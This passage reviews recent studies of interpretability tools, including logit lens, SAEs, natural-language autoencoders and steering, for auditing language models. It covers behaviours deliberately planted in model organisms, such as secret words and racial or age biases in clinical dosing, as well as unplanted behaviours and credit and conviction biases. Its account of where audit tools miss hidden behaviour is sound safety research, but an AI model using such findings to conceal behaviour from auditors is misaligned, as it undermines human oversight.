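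To find out why, Zhong and colleagues looked at how strongly each tool responded to each fact about a car, such as its colour. The logit lens responded mostly to what the prompt was about. 47% of the variation in its responses depended on which fact it was, and whether the model's rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the corresponding figures were 3% and 56%, so its responses depended mainly on what the model did with the facts.

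A feature for race could likewise be active on every application that mentions race, whether or not race affects the outcome. But even the methods that use gradients helped by only 3 to 5 points, and those tests used small models and clearly labelled facts.

Some of the tools' failures may have occurred because planting the rules damaged the models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool would score the same on a real product as on damaged models.

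### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that had not been planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt in various ways, collected 30 new responses to each version, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

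In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the values a function returns. For the inputs 10 and 2, it gave a range of 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To make each claim clearly true or false, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Another model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could consult one of three internal tools: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

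The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is an AUROC, the measure Ahsan and Wallace used for their race feature. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
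| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's predictions, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts, without success.

The predictors did use the tools. With them, Opus changed its answer on roughly one claim in ten, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. For the natural-language autoencoder, this shift lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% when the edit had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

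#### Both halves of the link, but not the link

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause in only three (0.6%). Checking every token of the conversation, rather than just those the predictor had chosen, raised this only to 1.2%. The count covers only the autoencoder, whose sentences are the easiest of the three outputs to check this way.

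Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, and adding them to the prediction based on the conversation improved the score by only 0.001. For example, Gemma had written a story about secret charity for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity from the story. The autoencoder described the philanthropy in the story, but at the word "Crew" it mentioned only a 1960s television show.

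If an auditor finds the concepts of Islam and terrorism active in the same passage, reading the activations is unlikely to show whether one concept led the model to the other.

#### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour. They think the difference is that planting a behaviour leaves a trace unrelated to the conversation. For example, a model trained to keep the word "gold" secret may have the concept of gold active when nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator only has to look for a concept that doesn't fit. This effect can be strong. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained their secret-word models with too little unrelated conversation, which made the internal tools look unrealistically good.

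When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so a tool that reports it adds nothing. With social bias, such a tool may or may not help. If an application states the applicant's religion, that religion will be active inside the model simply because it is in the text. But if a hobby or a postcode makes the model represent the applicant as Black, the concept would stand out, and a reader of the application might not have thought of it. OpenAI found its toxic persona feature by comparing a model before and after narrow training, which is closer to looking for planted behaviour.

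The study did not allow steering or ablation, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was meant to predict. Its findings therefore do not apply to edits like the one that removed racial gaps in hiring. Anyone who can run the model can also test an edited prompt directly instead of predicting its effect. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a warning about questions that no edited prompt can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour.

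Karvonen and colleagues also question whether internal tools are good at suggesting ideas, which is central to the case for treating the tools' findings as leads. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, someone had already noticed those behaviours, and an audit before release partly looks for behaviour that nobody has noticed. They accept that this is a different use.

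### Planted bias about race, gender and age

None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concerns a protected trait, and its results may not apply unchanged to bias, which can be harder to detect in a single conversation than flattery is. A model that gives Asian patients lower doses may look normal until someone compares its answers for different patients.

Wang, Bau and Wallace planted that bias in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Other versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, or the most aggressive treatment for young patients. They succeeded in planting a bias in 163 models. An investigator model, Gemma-4-31B, received ten of a model's answers and could ask it more questions and write new clinical cases. It then described any bias it had found, and a judge scored the description from 1 to 5.

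With outputs alone, the investigator did best on race and worst on age, largely because of differences in the models' written reasoning. When a model chose the biased answer, its reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44%, and age in 9%.

The researchers then added one of three tools: an SAE, steering towards honesty, or the Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens). All three helped with race, but steering lowered the average score by 0.21 for age, where the reasoning revealed least and help would have been most valuable.

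One model had to choose a dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the investigator correctly reported underdosing. The investigator scored 4.44 with the lens and 3.44 without it. But the model had also written that the patient's Asian origin might affect his metabolism, so an attentive reader already had a strong clue. In a case involving age, steering made a model mention lithium, a drug the patient was not taking. The investigator used its whole budget in one run on a supposed bias about bipolar disorder, and it did not test the patient's age in any of the steered runs. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.

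The output testing could have been more thorough. Without internal tools, the investigator used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns. It could have gone through a list of protected traits, changing one at a time in the same clinical case. Wang, Bau and Wallace themselves used matched cases to confirm that the planting had worked.

### Unplanted bias in credit and criminal justice

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared the two approaches on bias that models had picked up for themselves. They replaced a prompt's activations h with

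h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

where v is a direction for gender or race, v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far the prompt already lies along it. Subtracting ρv̂ makes the applicant neutral. The researchers then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and took the slope of the model's answers as its sensitivity to gender.

The study compared this slope with two output tests on 1,000 loan applicants. One test stated whether the applicant was male or female, and the other gave a first name instead. In the table, a negative score means the model predicted bad credit more often for men than for women.

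| Model | Internal test | Stated gender | Names used almost only by one sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Of these comparisons, this one supports internal tools most strongly. A tester who only stated the applicant's gender would have passed Llama and got the direction of the bias wrong for Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance. After the internal test disagreed with this simple output test, Cyberey and colleagues devised a better one using names, which supported the internal result in both models. On university admissions and medical questions, both internal and output tests found little bias in most models.

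The sizes are less comparable than they look because the internal score is the change from neutral to fully feminine, while the output scores are the whole gap between women and men. The gap for Llama also shrank to between −0.5 and −1.3 when the names were less strongly tied to one sex. Testers have long used names to study discrimination, so a competent tester might have found the bias without looking inside the model.

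The two methods gave opposite results on race. Cyberey and colleagues asked four models whether to convict a defendant, given only something the defendant had said. Steering towards "black" made all four more likely to convict, by 2 to 20 points depending on the model and the direction used, but stating that the defendant was black made all four less likely to convict, by 6 to 15 points. They treat this as a sign that output tests are unreliable, because their internal results at least agreed on which group the models disadvantaged. But the output test recorded how the models actually answered when the prompt stated race. If a court's case files state each defendant's race, the internal test would predict bias in the wrong direction.

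Neither study of protected traits covered religion, body weight or sexual content, so extending their results to those subjects is a guess. The findings from the clinical models suggest that the results there would depend a lot on how openly a model mentions the subject when it gives its reasons.
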